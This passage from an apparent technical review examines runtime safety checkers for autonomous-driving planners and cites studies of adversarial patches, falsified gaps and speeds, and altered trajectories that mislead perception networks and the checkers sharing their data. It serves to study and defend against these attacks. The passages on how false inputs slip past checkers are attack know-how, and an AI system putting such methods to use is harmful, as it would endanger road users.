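To catch this, the checker needs a route check, which compares the proposal with the route from the navigation system. The simplest version compares directions, which is too crude for the motorway exit. If the exit lane leaves the motorway at an angle of 3 degrees, a two-second trajectory at 27 m/s ends only 2.8 metres to the side. An ordinary lane change moves the car about 3.5 metres sideways, so a check that allows lane changes would also allow the exit. The checker would need a map detailed enough to show that the exit lane does not lead back to the route.

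The checker can also examine a longer stretch of driving. The car should pass the planned junctions in order, and the remaining distance should generally fall. Sun and colleagues call for defences of this kind that compare camera images, maps, satellite positioning and inertial sensors over time. Such a check may detect the diversion only after the car has left the motorway, but that can still be early enough to stop it reaching the attacker's destination.

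A car sometimes needs to leave its route, for example because of roadworks or a blocked lane. The navigation system can then calculate a new route for the checker to use. This only helps if the network that reads the camera images cannot change the route by itself. Otherwise, an attack on that network could change both the plan and the route the checker compares it with.

An intent check compares the trajectory with what the passenger originally asked for. If an attacker alters a written instruction before it reaches both the planner and the navigation system, the trajectory will match the route even though both are wrong. To catch this, the checker would need its own copy of the destination, stored when the passenger entered it. It could also ask the passenger to confirm any change.

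A wrong turn rarely requires emergency braking. The car can keep driving safely, warn the passenger and look for a way back, so a route check has more time than a collision check. Every correction must also pass the geometric check, because returning to the planned route could cause a crash if the car is already beside the barrier at the exit.

### Output rules behind an attacked planner

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested attacks on an end-to-end planner whose output goes through a geometric trajectory check with a verified backup. A few teams have tested simpler rules in place of that check.

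*Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested three complete driving systems, NEAT, TCP and Rails, by placing adversarial patches in the CARLA driving simulator. The patches were meant to make the car stop or steer out of its lane. The attacker knew the image network's parameters but had no access to the controller or the rules that processed its output, and could not change the satellite positioning data.

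NEAT and TCP have a basic route check. If the network's planned positions point too far from the next target on the route, the system ignores them and steers towards the target. Wong and colleagues found that this rule and the controller that turns planned positions into steering could override the network even when a patch had misled it. To make the car leave its lane, an attack had to get past both of them too.

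Attacks that stopped the car often worked across the different systems. This fits the rule's purpose, since it corrects the direction of travel and does nothing to get a stopped car moving.

The patches were designed against the network alone, so the result does not show how well the rule would withstand an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew the permitted deviation could try to stay just below it. The attack by Sun and colleagues also diverted TCP, on 13 of 14 routes with a single junction, although the two teams may have used different versions of the system. Even without an attacker, such rules can cause errors in normal driving, according to earlier research cited by Wong and colleagues.

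In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested protection for OpenPilot, which steers and controls the speed of ordinary cars under a driver's supervision. They inserted errors directly into the network's outputs rather than showing patches to the camera, and took the error sizes from earlier patch experiments. One kind of error changed the estimated distance to the car ahead, and the other changed the planned curvature of the path.

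One safeguard checked only whether each command was within a permitted range, from braking at 3.5 m/s² to accelerating at 2 m/s². A command to accelerate at 1 m/s² towards a stationary car would pass, because the range does not depend on the surroundings. The limit on braking would also have blocked a hard emergency stop if the team had not given the emergency brake priority.

The emergency brake used time to collision, with settings that start braking at a gap of about 53 metres when a car at 50 mph approaches one at 30 mph. The team tested it with false distance data, with data from an independent sensor, and switched off, and concluded that independent sensors were critical. Steering attacks remained difficult to stop. An emergency brake monitors the vehicle ahead, so it may not detect a danger when the car drifts out of its lane, although the team found that braking could prevent some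 of these accidents too. Highly alert simulated drivers did considerably better against steering attacks.

In simulation, these basic safeguards and the driver's intervention sometimes prevented more accidents than a machine-learning defence. Chen and colleagues also found that the safeguards can conflict. For example, their simulated driver held the steering wheel still during emergency braking, which does not help if an attack has already turned the car towards the edge of the road.

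*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a test on a small rover. A learned controller requests a speed, and a simpler controller lowers the speed limit in stages inside a series of safety zones. The simple controller runs in a separate virtual machine without internet access, so an attacker who takes over the learned controller cannot reach the simple one from there. The simple controller limited the unsafe speeds in a simulated attack, which the team admits "might not be a proper cyber-attack". The test involved no adversarial input, but an excessive speed request reaches the simple controller in the same form whatever its cause.

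Tests with badly trained planners are relevant for the same reason. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) applied a safety filter with no learned parts to the output of an undertrained driving policy. Without the filter, the policy's average number of collisions ranged from 7.0 to 28.6 across four traffic scenarios. With it, there were no collisions in five runs of each scenario. However, an undertrained policy makes bad proposals by accident, whereas an attacker would search for ones that the filter misses.

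*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) studied four end-to-end planners without an attacker and found that in 71% to 85% of the colliding trajectories, the planner had detected the object it was about to hit. A geometric check using only the planner's own detections might have caught many of these trajectories. But an attack on the camera could corrupt the detections as well as the trajectory.

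## When the attack also misleads the checker

A checker that shares its scene data with the planner can calculate correctly and still accept a dangerous trajectory. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 30 m/s is 40 metres behind another travelling at 25 m/s. The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formula requires a gap of at least 56.3 metres, so the checker rejects the proposal to hold speed. But if an attack makes the perception software report a gap of 60 metres, the checker accepts the same proposal.

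### A 40-metre gap reported as 60 metres

More tests do not help if they all use the same false gap. The time to collision (TTC) rises from 8 to 12 seconds, which makes the proposal look even safer. The reachable set of the car ahead moves 20 metres too far forward, so the checker treats 20 metres of road as free even though the car could be there.

Suppose the reported gap stays 20 metres too long. The follower closes at 5 m/s, so the reported gap falls to 56.3 metres after about 0.7 seconds, and only then does the checker intervene. The true gap is now 36.3 metres. If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² at that moment, the follower responds as RSS prescribes but has 20 metres less than it needs. By the time they collide, the car ahead has almost stopped, and the impact speed is about:

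√(2be)

Here b is the follower's braking deceleration, 6 m/s² in the example, and e is the error in the gap. An error of 20 metres gives an impact at 15.5 m/s (56 km/h), and an error of 1 metre gives 3.5 m/s (12 km/h). Even a small error therefore breaks the guarantee, though the crash would be much less severe.

A false speed can have the same effect. If the perception software reports the correct gap but gives the speed of the car ahead as 30 m/s instead of 25 m/s, the required distance falls from 56.3 to 39.1 metres. The true gap of 40 metres then passes the check, and the TTC becomes infinite.

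Such an error breaks the first of the five premises in the safety argument for Brüdigam and colleagues' motorway planner. The planner allows for an error of 0.25 metres along the road, and 20 metres is 80 times that. A backup trajectory stored before the attack began is still safe, because the planner checked it against accurate data. At the next step, however, the planner may compute a new backup from the false scene and overwrite the safe one. Neither optimisation fails, so the system has no sign of a problem.

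Attacks on different sensors often lead to the same few errors. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists false objects, missed objects and incorrect locations, and proposes inserting such errors between perception and planning to test their effect on safety. The tester then doesn't have to model a particular sensor or attack. A missed object is the hardest error for a checker, because it can't test the distance between the planned trajectory and an object it doesn't know about.

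*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulates missed obstacles, false detections, biased distances and unstable readings to test automatic emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Most defences against lidar attacks try to improve perception, but the paper argues that this may not be enough if the safety controllers behave unpredictably when perception fails.

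### Forecasts that an attacker can change by driving

An attacker can also mislead the trajectory predictor while the perceived scene stays correct. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested three predictors on recorded urban and motorway traffic. They shifted one vehicle's path by at most 1 metre at any point and kept its speed and acceleration within the usual range for the dataset. The average forecast error rose by 167%. In 62.2% of attacks, the forecast shifted by more than 1.85 metres, or half a lane width. A sideways shift of that size can put the predicted path in the wrong lane.

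The attack is weaker when it has to last. On one urban dataset, 53.6% of the shifts exceeded half a lane width when the attacker targeted a single forecast, but 22% did when the attacker had to mislead every forecast for three seconds. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, notes that studies of attacks on predictors show success in isolated frames but don't analyse whether the effect lasts. It adds that a false forecast leads to a collision or hard braking only if the vehicle being forecast is close enough to interact with the victim.

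Trajectron++ was the most accurate of the three predictors in normal traffic, but under attack a simpler network, FQA, had a smaller error on two of the three datasets. FQA relies mainly on a vehicle's last two positions, so changes to earlier positions have little effect on it. Adding a map to Trajectron++ reduced its error under attack by 31%. Attackers without access to a predictor's internal workings did about as well as those with full access.

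In one case, Zhang and colleagues changed the path of a car driving straight ahead by up to half a metre, which made it appear to be cutting in. The forecast's average sideways error rose from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. The automated car's planning rules then required braking at 12 m/s², more than most tyres can deliver even on a dry road. The team reproduced the attack in a simulator with Baidu Apollo 6.0, a complete driving system. The opposite error would be more dangerous for a checker, because forecasting that a car about to cut in will drive straight could make an unsafe proposal look safe.

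The team also tried to detect these attacks while the car was driving. The altered paths change acceleration unusually often, so the detector flagged any vehicle whose acceleration varied too much. It caught 88% of the altered paths but also flagged 27% of normal ones. If one nearby vehicle in 1,000 were an attacker, only about one alarm in 300 would be correct.

When the detector flagged a path, the software smoothed it before making a forecast. This reduced the error under attack by 12% and raised the error in normal traffic by 6%. Smoothing every path reduced the error under attack by 13% but raised the error in normal traffic by 28%. Smoothing only flagged paths therefore avoided most of the added error in normal traffic, but most of the attack's effect remained.

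Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) found in *AdvDO* that about a tenth of the altered paths generated by this method turned more sharply than a car realistically can. After they corrected the limits, the method raised the average error of a predictor called AgentFormer only from 1.83 to 1.88 metres. Their own attack used a model of vehicle motion to keep every path drivable, and it raised the error to 3.39 metres. Human judges thought only 4.4% of these paths broke traffic rules.

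### Model predictive control behind an attacked predictor

A larger forecast error does not necessarily cause a crash, so *AdvDO* also connects the attacked predictor to two planners. One follows fixed rules and stays in the middle of its lane. The other uses model predictive control (MPC) and can steer around obstacles. *AdvDO* tests each planner with a single six-second plan and with a new plan every half second.

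| Planner | New plan | Collisions in 150 scenes | Road departures in 150 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Never | 26 | None |
| MPC | Never | 10 | 43 |
| Rule-based | Every 0.5 s | 12 | None |
| MPC | Every 0.5 s | 7 | 23 |

The rule-based planner cannot avoid a head-on collision, which helps explain why it crashed more often. The MPC planner avoided more collisions but often left the road. Its optimisation assumes the forecast is correct, so when the forecast is wrong, it can choose a plan that suits the predicted traffic but not the actual traffic. Regular replanning roughly halved the number of road departures, probably because each new plan starts from the vehicles' actual positions.

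Cao and colleagues do not report comparable figures for the planners without an attack, so some of these failures may have other causes. The other vehicles also replayed recorded movements, so they could not react. In one collision, the attack made the automated car stop and the vehicle behind ran into it, but a real driver might have braked in time.

A second study with several of the same researchers, *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022), tried to make the predictor itself more robust by training AgentFormer on attacked paths as well as normal ones. Attacks caused an MPC-based planner to collide in 10 cases with the original predictor and in none with the retrained one.

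The team also tested Social-GAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) that predicts trajectories. The table shows the average forecast error in metres when an attacker could change each past position by up to 1 metre. For each forecast, the team scored only the best of five predicted trajectories.

| Training or defence | AgentFormer, no attack | AgentFormer, attack | Social-GAN, no attack | Social-GAN, attack |
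|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.86 | 8.57 | 4.80 | 20.15 |
| Detection and smoothing | 2.03 | 7.59 | 5.37 | 17.39 |
| Training on attacked paths | 1.95 | 2.86 | 5.07 | 6.94 |

Training a generator against a discriminator evidently gave Social-GAN no protection, since its error quadrupled under attack. Training on attacked paths was far more effective and raised error on normal inputs by only about 5% to 6%. The attacks were idealised, because the attacker altered the recorded positions directly and a real car might not be able to follow all the resulting paths. The improvement may not extend to kinds of attack not included in the training.

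Later attacks need less information about the predictor. *DTP-Attack* (2026) presents a "decision-based" black-box method, which uses only whether an attempt succeeded, not a score of how close it came. Li and colleagues also list UTCIA, which generates "universal" changes to trajectory data, meaning changes that work on many inputs. An attacker with such a method would not need a separate calculation for each scene.

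### False forecasts and false positions

A learned risk score depends directly on the forecast. In the earlier example with CSP-GAN-LSTM, a forecast of braking gave a TTC of 3.4 seconds and a gap of 7 metres after three seconds. If an attack changes the forecast to constant speed, the TTC rises to 8 seconds and the gap to 25 metres. Both measures come from the same forecast, so one cannot be used to check the other.

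A false forecast does not mislead a check based on reachable sets, because the sets do not depend on the forecast. In the planner of Brüdigam and colleagues, a false forecast could lead the stochastic problem to propose a bad lane change, but the backup search would still reject it if it left no safe trajectory. The attack would then delay the car without making it unsafe, as long as the attacker's car stayed within the assumed limits and traffic rules.

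RSS's safe-distance formula resists false forecasts for the same reason. But both methods rely on measured positions and speeds, so false positions can still mislead them.

A checker needs accurate positions even if it also tests the trajectory's shape. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), one attack raised a network's average trajectory error about sixtyfold at one intersection. The trajectories often stayed smooth while they left the lane or broke the rules of the intersection. A checker that tested only smoothness and physical limits would accept many of them.

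### False data in a driver assistance system

The OpenPilot tests by Chen and colleagues show how much protection a safeguard loses when it uses the same false data as the system it checks. They tested three errors, which were a false distance to the car ahead, a false road curvature, and both together. They ran each error 120 times, ten for each combination of six driving scenarios and two starting distances. Even without an attack, OpenPilot crashed in 12 of 120 runs, and ten of those crashes happened in the scenario where the car ahead braked suddenly to a stop.

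The false distance to the car ahead was 10 metres too long when that car was within 80 metres, 15 metres too long within 25 metres, and 38 within 20 metres. The curvature error was 3%, enough to change the steering angle by up to 10 degrees. Without a safeguard, every run with an error ended in an accident. At about 2 metres, OpenPilot also stopped detecting the car ahead and accelerated into it.

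The next table shows the share of these accidents that each combination of safeguards prevented. The simulated driver took 2.5 seconds to react, and the "command limits" are the fixed limits on acceleration and braking.

| Safeguards | False distance | False curvature | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake with false data | 19.2% | 40.0% | 25.8% |
| Emergency brake with independent data | 100% | 40.8% | 41.7% |
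| Driver | 40.0% | 48.3% | 69.2% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.0% | 45.8% | 38.3% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency brake with false data | 50.8% | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency brake with independent data | 100% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| Machine-learning defence | 32.5% | 40.0% | 23.1% |

The brake was strong enough to prevent the collisions, but when it used the false distance, it activated in only 19.2% of runs, the same share in which it prevented an accident. For example, when the true gap is 19 metres, the false reading is 57 metres, which is above the 53-metre threshold described earlier, so the brake would not activate. With independent data, it activated in every run.

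When the attack changed only the curvature, giving the emergency brake independent data made almost no difference, because the brake does not monitor the lane. The brake prevented some of these accidents only because the car accelerated towards the vehicle ahead, which triggered braking before the car left the lane. A checker therefore needs both reliable data and a test for the kind of danger the attack creates.

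The safeguards also interfered with one another. When both values were false, the driver alone prevented 69.2% of accidents, but the driver, command limits and independent emergency brake together prevented only 51.7%. Chen and colleagues explain that the emergency brake had priority and overrode the driver, who was better at preventing lane departures. But the driver and command limits prevented only 38.3% without the emergency brake, so the brake cannot be the whole explanation. The command limits may also have interfered with the driver.

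The machine-learning defence performed poorly even though it had accurate data. It compared OpenPilot's commands with those of a small network and switched to the network's commands when the difference became too large. With the false distance, this cut collisions with the car ahead from 82.5% of runs to 1.7%, but the network's commands led to more lane departures and collisions with cars alongside, which rose from 17.5% to 65.8%.

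Faster reactions helped most against steering errors. A driver who reacted in 1 second prevented 77.5% of the accidents that false curvature caused, compared with 40.0% for a driver who took 3.5 seconds. Cutting road friction to a quarter of normal reduced the share of curvature accidents prevented from 47.3% to 18.3% when the defenses were a driver, command limits and an emergency brake that used false data.

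These figures come from one simulator, with a simulated driver that follows fixed rules. The brake prevented every accident in the 120 runs with independent data, but even if those runs were statistically independent, the true failure rate could still be about 2.5%. The comparison between false and independent data is more reliable than the exact percentages, because both conditions used the same brake in the same scenarios.

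### When the optimisation has no defined answer

An attack can also interfere with the calculation itself. In *Beyond NaN*, Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2023) studied neural networks whose final layer solves an optimisation problem. The earlier layers set some of the numbers in that problem. The team found inputs for which the solver returned "NaN" ("not a number") instead of a decision.

The failure comes from constraints of the form Ax = b, where x is the decision and the network calculates the matrix A. If one constraint becomes empty or a combination of others, the solver may be unable to calculate a solution. Engineers measure how close a matrix is to this state with its condition number:

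κ = σ_max / σ_min

The singular values σ describe how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in different directions, and κ becomes infinite when the smallest singular value is zero. Very large values of κ can also cause failures because computers store numbers with limited precision.

One of the team's tests used a speed planner whose inputs are an image of a traffic sign, the car's speed, its distance to the destination and its distance to the car ahead. The attacker could change only the image of the sign, but the most effective attack still produced an undefined output for all 30 images the team tried.

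As a defence, the team raised any singular value below σ_max / B to that threshold, which keeps the condition number at or below a chosen limit B. With this defence, no attack in their tests produced an undefined output. However, the solver works on a slightly different problem, so its answer may not satisfy the original constraints exactly. A lower B makes the calculation more stable but allows a larger change to the problem. In the speed planner, the defence also reduced the average test error, partly because undefined or unstable results can occur even without an attack.

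How a checker handles undefined results also matters. Standard floating-point arithmetic represents an undefined result as NaN, and every "less than" or "greater than" comparison with NaN is false. A rule that rejects a trajectory if its gap is less than the required distance would therefore accept one whose gap is undefined. It is safer to accept a trajectory only if its gap is at least the required distance.

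Wong and colleagues argue that a fixed default action is not a safe response to an undefined output, because the right action depends on the situation. Braking may be correct behind a slowing lorry but wrong during a lane change with a car close behind. A stored backup avoids part of this problem, because the planner calculated it for the traffic around the car at the previous step. The motorway planner can treat an undefined result like any other failed optimisation, by applying the next input from the stored backup and trying again 0.2 seconds later.

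Following the stored backup protects the car only if the backup is sound. If the attack also falsified the scene when the planner calculated the backup, following it may cause a crash. If the optimisation keeps failing, the car eventually brakes to a stop.

Solvers can also return a wrong answer that looks valid. Researchers have found bugs in popular solvers that could lead to solutions violating the constraints. A checker can detect many of these errors by testing the answer against the original constraints, which is much easier than solving the problem again. However, this requires correct constraints, which depend on the perceived scene.

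### Separate data for the checker

The OpenPilot results support giving the checker its own sensors, but the checker also needs a rule for when its readings disagree with the planner's. If the planner's camera reports a gap of 60 metres and the checker's radar reports 40 metres, the checker can use the smaller value and reject the proposal. An attacker would then have to falsify both readings to get the unsafe proposal accepted. However, falsifying one could be enough to make the car brake unnecessarily.

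With three sources, the checker can use the middle value. If the readings are 40, 41 and 60 metres, it uses 41 metres, so a single false reading cannot hide the car ahead or make one appear close by. This protection fails when an attack affects two sources in the same direction.

Using several sources gives less protection when one attack often misleads more than one of them. Suppose an attack misleads each of two sources in 1% of attempts. If the failures are independent, it misleads both in 0.01% of attempts. If a tenth of the attacks that mislead the first source also mislead the second, it misleads both in 0.1% of attempts, ten times as often. Shared maps, satellite positioning or perception software could all make sources fail together, even if they use different types of sensor.

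A checker that uses a second trajectory predictor is only weakly independent of the first. Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial paths designed for one predictor on two others, and 90.25% of the paths still increased the forecast error. The effect was usually smaller than on the original target, and Trajectron++ was the least affected. The checker would be safer if it used reachable sets computed with positions from a separate sensor.

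According to Chen and colleagues, the emergency brake in some production cars may use the same network predictions as the driver assistance system, while other models have separate sensors for it. Some vehicles switch the emergency brake off when the assistance system is active. A car with both functions therefore may not have two independent layers of protection.

OpenPilot enforces its command limits in a separate device between its main software and the car. An error in the main network cannot change those limits, but they do not account for surrounding traffic.

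### Margins and sampled errors

An engineer can widen the safety margin instead of adding a sensor. If the reported gap may be up to e metres too long, the checker adds e to the required distance. In the motorway example, a margin of 20 metres raises the requirement from 56.3 to 76.3 metres, so the checker correctly rejects the false gap of 60 metres.

The margin works only if e is the largest possible error. The largest distance error in the OpenPilot tests, 38 metres, would raise the required distance to 94.3 metres. That is almost the 95 metres needed behind a stationary car, which is too cautious for normal traffic. No such margin helps if the perception software fails to detect the car ahead.

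A checker can reduce the possible error by comparing each reading with earlier ones. If the gap to the car ahead appears to grow by 20 metres in 0.2 seconds, that car would have to be pulling away at 100 m/s. The checker can reject that reading and work from the last credible position, with a reachable set that grows over time. The OpenPilot errors included such a jump at a distance of 20 metres, so this test might have caught them. It would miss an error that grows slowly enough to look like normal driving.

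Another approach is to plan for a selection of possible errors instead of the largest one. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) trained a model to generate sensor errors likely to cause a collision at an intersection. The first version needed 1,000 processing steps per sample. They then used GAN training to produce a one-step version, which cut the time for 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28.

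While the car is still far enough from the intersection, the planner works as follows:

1. Measure the position and speed of the other vehicle.
2. Generate 200 sequences of possible sensor errors and simulate what would happen with each.
3. Keep the 40 simulations in which the two vehicles come closest.
4. Choose the actions that keep the car as far as possible from the other vehicle's positions in those simulations.
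5. Apply the first action and repeat.

The planner collided in 11 of 130,000 simulated runs, compared with 29 for a standard car-following controller. It was also late slightly less often, although both failed to reach their destination within the time limit in about 86% of runs. A checker could use the same samples to test whether a proposed trajectory stays safe under many different errors.

The samples are less useful against an attacker. Wang and colleagues assume normally distributed errors centred on zero and a single other vehicle that follows a known driving model. If sensor errors were small and random, a distance reading that stays 20 metres too long would be extremely unlikely, so the sampler would rarely generate it. When the other vehicle came from the opposite direction, the faster sampler also covered fewer of the known kinds of failure, about 20% compared with 90% for the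 slower version.

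## Computing time, needless interventions and forced stops

Testing a trajectory takes time, and the car keeps moving while the checker calculates. A cautious checker also rejects some safe trajectories, and each rejection can make the car brake, swerve or stop. An attacker who can't get a dangerous trajectory past the checker may settle for causing these needless interventions.

### The time budget

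The check has to finish within one planning cycle. At 30 m/s, a car covers 3 metres in a tenth of a second, and any delay adds to the reaction time in the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formula. In the earlier example, increasing the reaction time from 0.5 to 0.6 seconds increases the required gap from 56.3 to 60.4 metres. The increase is more than 3 metres because the formula assumes the car may accelerate until it reacts.

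The data also goes out of date during computation. If perception takes 100 milliseconds and the check takes 36, the result applies to a scene that is 136 milliseconds old, and the car has moved 4.1 metres since then. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists fresh state estimates among the conditions for a working safety filter. The filter also needs justified limits on the error in those estimates, a correction the machine can carry out, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

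Reachable sets long seemed too slow to compute while driving. The software described in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff, 2020) looks three to six seconds ahead, according to *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a press release from the Technical University of Munich. The car may follow only routes for which the software has also found an emergency manoeuvre. Simplified models make the calculation fast enough. These models let road users move more freely than real ones can, so the sets include every real movement but are also larger, which leads to more rejected routes.

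Two related papers give run times. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff) tests its method with a BMW on a track and on recorded city traffic. *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (Gruber and Althoff) uses two simulated scenes.

| Test | Scene | Processor | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pek and Althoff, track | One obstacle, vehicle or pedestrian | Intel i7-6900K, slowed to 1.2 GHz | 13 to 26 ms |
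| Pek and Althoff, recordings | Dense city traffic, 5 seconds ahead | Probably the same | 36 ms on average |
| Gruber and Althoff, junction | Three other vehicles, 1.7 seconds ahead | Intel i7-7820HQ, one thread | 12 ms |
| Gruber and Althoff, motorway | Two other vehicles, 1.7 seconds ahead | Intel i7-7820HQ, one thread | 3 ms |

Pek and Althoff's times include planning the fail-safe trajectory, while Gruber and Althoff's cover only the check. All of these times fit within a 50-millisecond cycle, but a busy junction can have more than 100 road users.

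To handle heavy traffic, Gruber and Althoff start with a crude calculation. It assumes that another vehicle can accelerate without limit up to a maximum speed, so its possible positions form a disc. If the planned path stays clear of the disc, the check is finished. Otherwise, the software adds a model with limited acceleration and then one that follows the lanes, each of which shrinks the set of possible positions. It also reuses sets from the previous cycle, which still contain every possible position as long as the assumptions hold. The method was 7.9 times as fast as the full calculation at the junction and 47.4 times as fast on the motorway. The full calculation would therefore have taken about 95 milliseconds at the junction and about 140 on the motorway, where it would have exceeded the 100 milliseconds between measurements.

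If time runs out, the car follows the fail-safe manoeuvre it has already verified, much as the motorway planner uses its stored backup.

The published times are favourable because the team stopped timing as soon as a plan passed, whereas a plan that fails has to go through all three models. The software also discards its old sets when another driver breaks a traffic rule it had relied on. The check is therefore likely to be slowest in dangerous situations, and an attacker might slow it further by driving illegally.

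Learned estimators are not always faster. The one-step sampler of sensor errors described earlier took 0.28 seconds for 1,000 samples, longer than the motorway planner's 0.2-second cycle. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) proposes a network for safety verification because accurate reachability analysis is too slow in complex traffic and faster approximations often overestimate risk. But a network can underestimate risk, so speed alone does not make it a suitable replacement. *Physical AI* calls for evidence of a learned check's calibration, coverage and timing.

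In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a learned planner, even with a safety filter, needed 3.6 times less computing than a model predictive control (MPC) planner on an AMD Ryzen 7 5800H processor. The test involved a single car drifting round bends, so it is weak evidence for how the planner would perform in traffic.

### False alarms per hour

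A checker with a strict threshold misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. Suppose a car is closing on another at 5 m/s. A time-to-collision threshold of 3 seconds triggers at a gap of 15 metres, and one of 8 seconds at 40 metres. The 8-second threshold leaves more room if the car ahead brakes suddenly, but it interrupts many drivers who are about to overtake.

Even a very low error rate can cause frequent needless interventions. A checker that runs 10 times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it rejects one safe trajectory in 10,000, it causes 3.6 needless interventions an hour, assuming each rejection leads to a separate intervention.

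Pek and Althoff measured a much higher rate. They recorded four drives of about 23 minutes each through urban and country traffic near Munich, and afterwards checked the human driver's inputs as if a planner had proposed them. On the drive with the most rejections, the software rejected 101 of 6,157 inputs. The team examined each rejection by hand, and its percentages correspond to these numbers:

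| Reason for the rejection | Number | Team's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Uncertain data about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | False alarm |
| Solver failed to find a trajectory | 14 | False alarm |
| Vehicle ahead drove off the map into a car park | 7 | False alarm |

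The 54 false alarms are 0.9% of all checks, or about 316 an hour at 10 checks a second. A passenger might also regard the 18 rejections caused by uncertain data as needless, which would bring the total to 72 of 101. Better software could prevent many of the false alarms without lowering the safety standard, for example by including right-of-way rules.

These errors come in clusters because consecutive checks examine nearly the same scene with the same model. All seven false alarms in the last row came from one vehicle. The longest needless intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. Pek and Althoff think passengers would not have noticed it immediately. They calculated the slowdown and its duration from recordings, so the car never braked and the drivers behind never had to respond.

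### Waiting for a second alarm

An engineer can reduce needless interventions by making the checker wait for several alarms in a row before intervening, but this helps less when false alarms cluster. If false alarms were independent and occurred once in 10,000 checks, three in a row would happen about once in 28 million hours. If each false alarm instead has an 80% chance of continuing into the next check, the 3.6 false alarms an hour form 0.72 clusters an hour, averaging five checks each. A checker that waits for three alarms in a row would still intervene needlessly in 64% of these clusters, or 0.46 times an hour.

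The rule also delays every justified intervention by at least two checks, or 0.2 seconds. In the RSS example, this raises the required gap from 56.3 to 64.6 metres. If a real danger triggers the alarm in only 90% of checks and the errors are independent, the chance of three alarms in the first three checks is 73%.

Waiting may suit a learned risk score, but it defeats a check that requires a backup trajectory, because the car loses its guarantee as soon as it carries out a proposal that leaves no backup. Pek and Althoff instead gain time by starting the fail-safe trajectory at the last moment when the car can still escape. Until then, the car can follow the verified part of its old plan while the planner looks for a new plan that passes. In two track tests, the last moment came 3.25 and 7 seconds after the start of the plan.

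*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) sets a limit on needless overrides. Its filter tries many random continuations of a proposal and overrides it only when a randomly drawn continuation is unlikely to be safe. The limit depends on how the filter draws the continuations. If only 1% of continuations are safe, 300 independent samples will all be unsafe about 5% of the time, so the filter could reject a proposal that has a safe continuation.

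### The price of caution

A robot that never moves would score well on collision counts alone. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) therefore counts separately how often a simulated agent reaches its goal, gets stuck, uses its backup or hits something. It measures progress only in the 109 of 150 runs where the start and the goal are on the same side of an obstacle, so that goals that were hard to reach anyway don't count against the filter.

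*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) also treats stalling and abrupt braking as failures. It warns that a run-time check using the planner's own forecasts has the same limitations as those forecasts, so it can be cautious in the wrong places.

In the TUM press release, Althoff says the safety module did not reduce driving performance in simulations based on real traffic. Other results vary by task, as with the AEGIS safety layer, and by metric. For the drifting car, a predictive safety filter reduced the average sideways error by 26%, but the typical speed error rose from 0.46 to 0.48 m/s.

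Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated when an alarm is worth acting on. They tested robot arms in simulation by restoring saved moments from each attempt and trying different responses. For a monitor that stops the robot and starts again, the highest false-alarm rate that still saves time is:

f* = p / (1 − p) × S / F

Here p is the share of attempts that would fail, S is the average cost saved by stopping a failing attempt early, and F is the extra cost of a false alarm, including the reset and the new attempt. If 10% of attempts would fail and F is four times S, f* is 2.8%.

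In tests, even an ideal detector that recognised every failure immediately would save computing time only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. This rate applies to a whole attempt, so with 20 independent checks per attempt, a 2% limit allows a false-alarm rate of only about 0.1% per check. With a real monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate, each completed task took more computing time than with no monitor.

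The formula includes time and resets but not injuries. A missed danger on the road can kill someone, which makes S much larger and justifies more false alarms. The result still shows why engineers should judge a checker together with the response it triggers, and why the same checker can be useful in dangerous traffic but a nuisance on a quiet road.

### Training a policy to need fewer interventions

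A checker rejects fewer trajectories when the planner proposes fewer unsafe ones. Planners can be trained to do this by penalising each intervention during reinforcement learning, but Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) found the penalty hard to tune in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In one task, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect on how often the safety layer intervened. With a penalty of 0.1, the agent learned to avoid interventions above all else and performed badly.

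They instead check each proposed action before the robot starts it. The software simulates the whole action followed by a stop, and compares it with the reachable sets of people and obstacles. If the two overlap, it changes the action in one of two ways:

- Proactive replacement tries random actions until one passes.
- Proactive projection looks for a safe position close to where the robot wanted to go.

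The fail-safe layer continues to check every smaller step while the robot moves.

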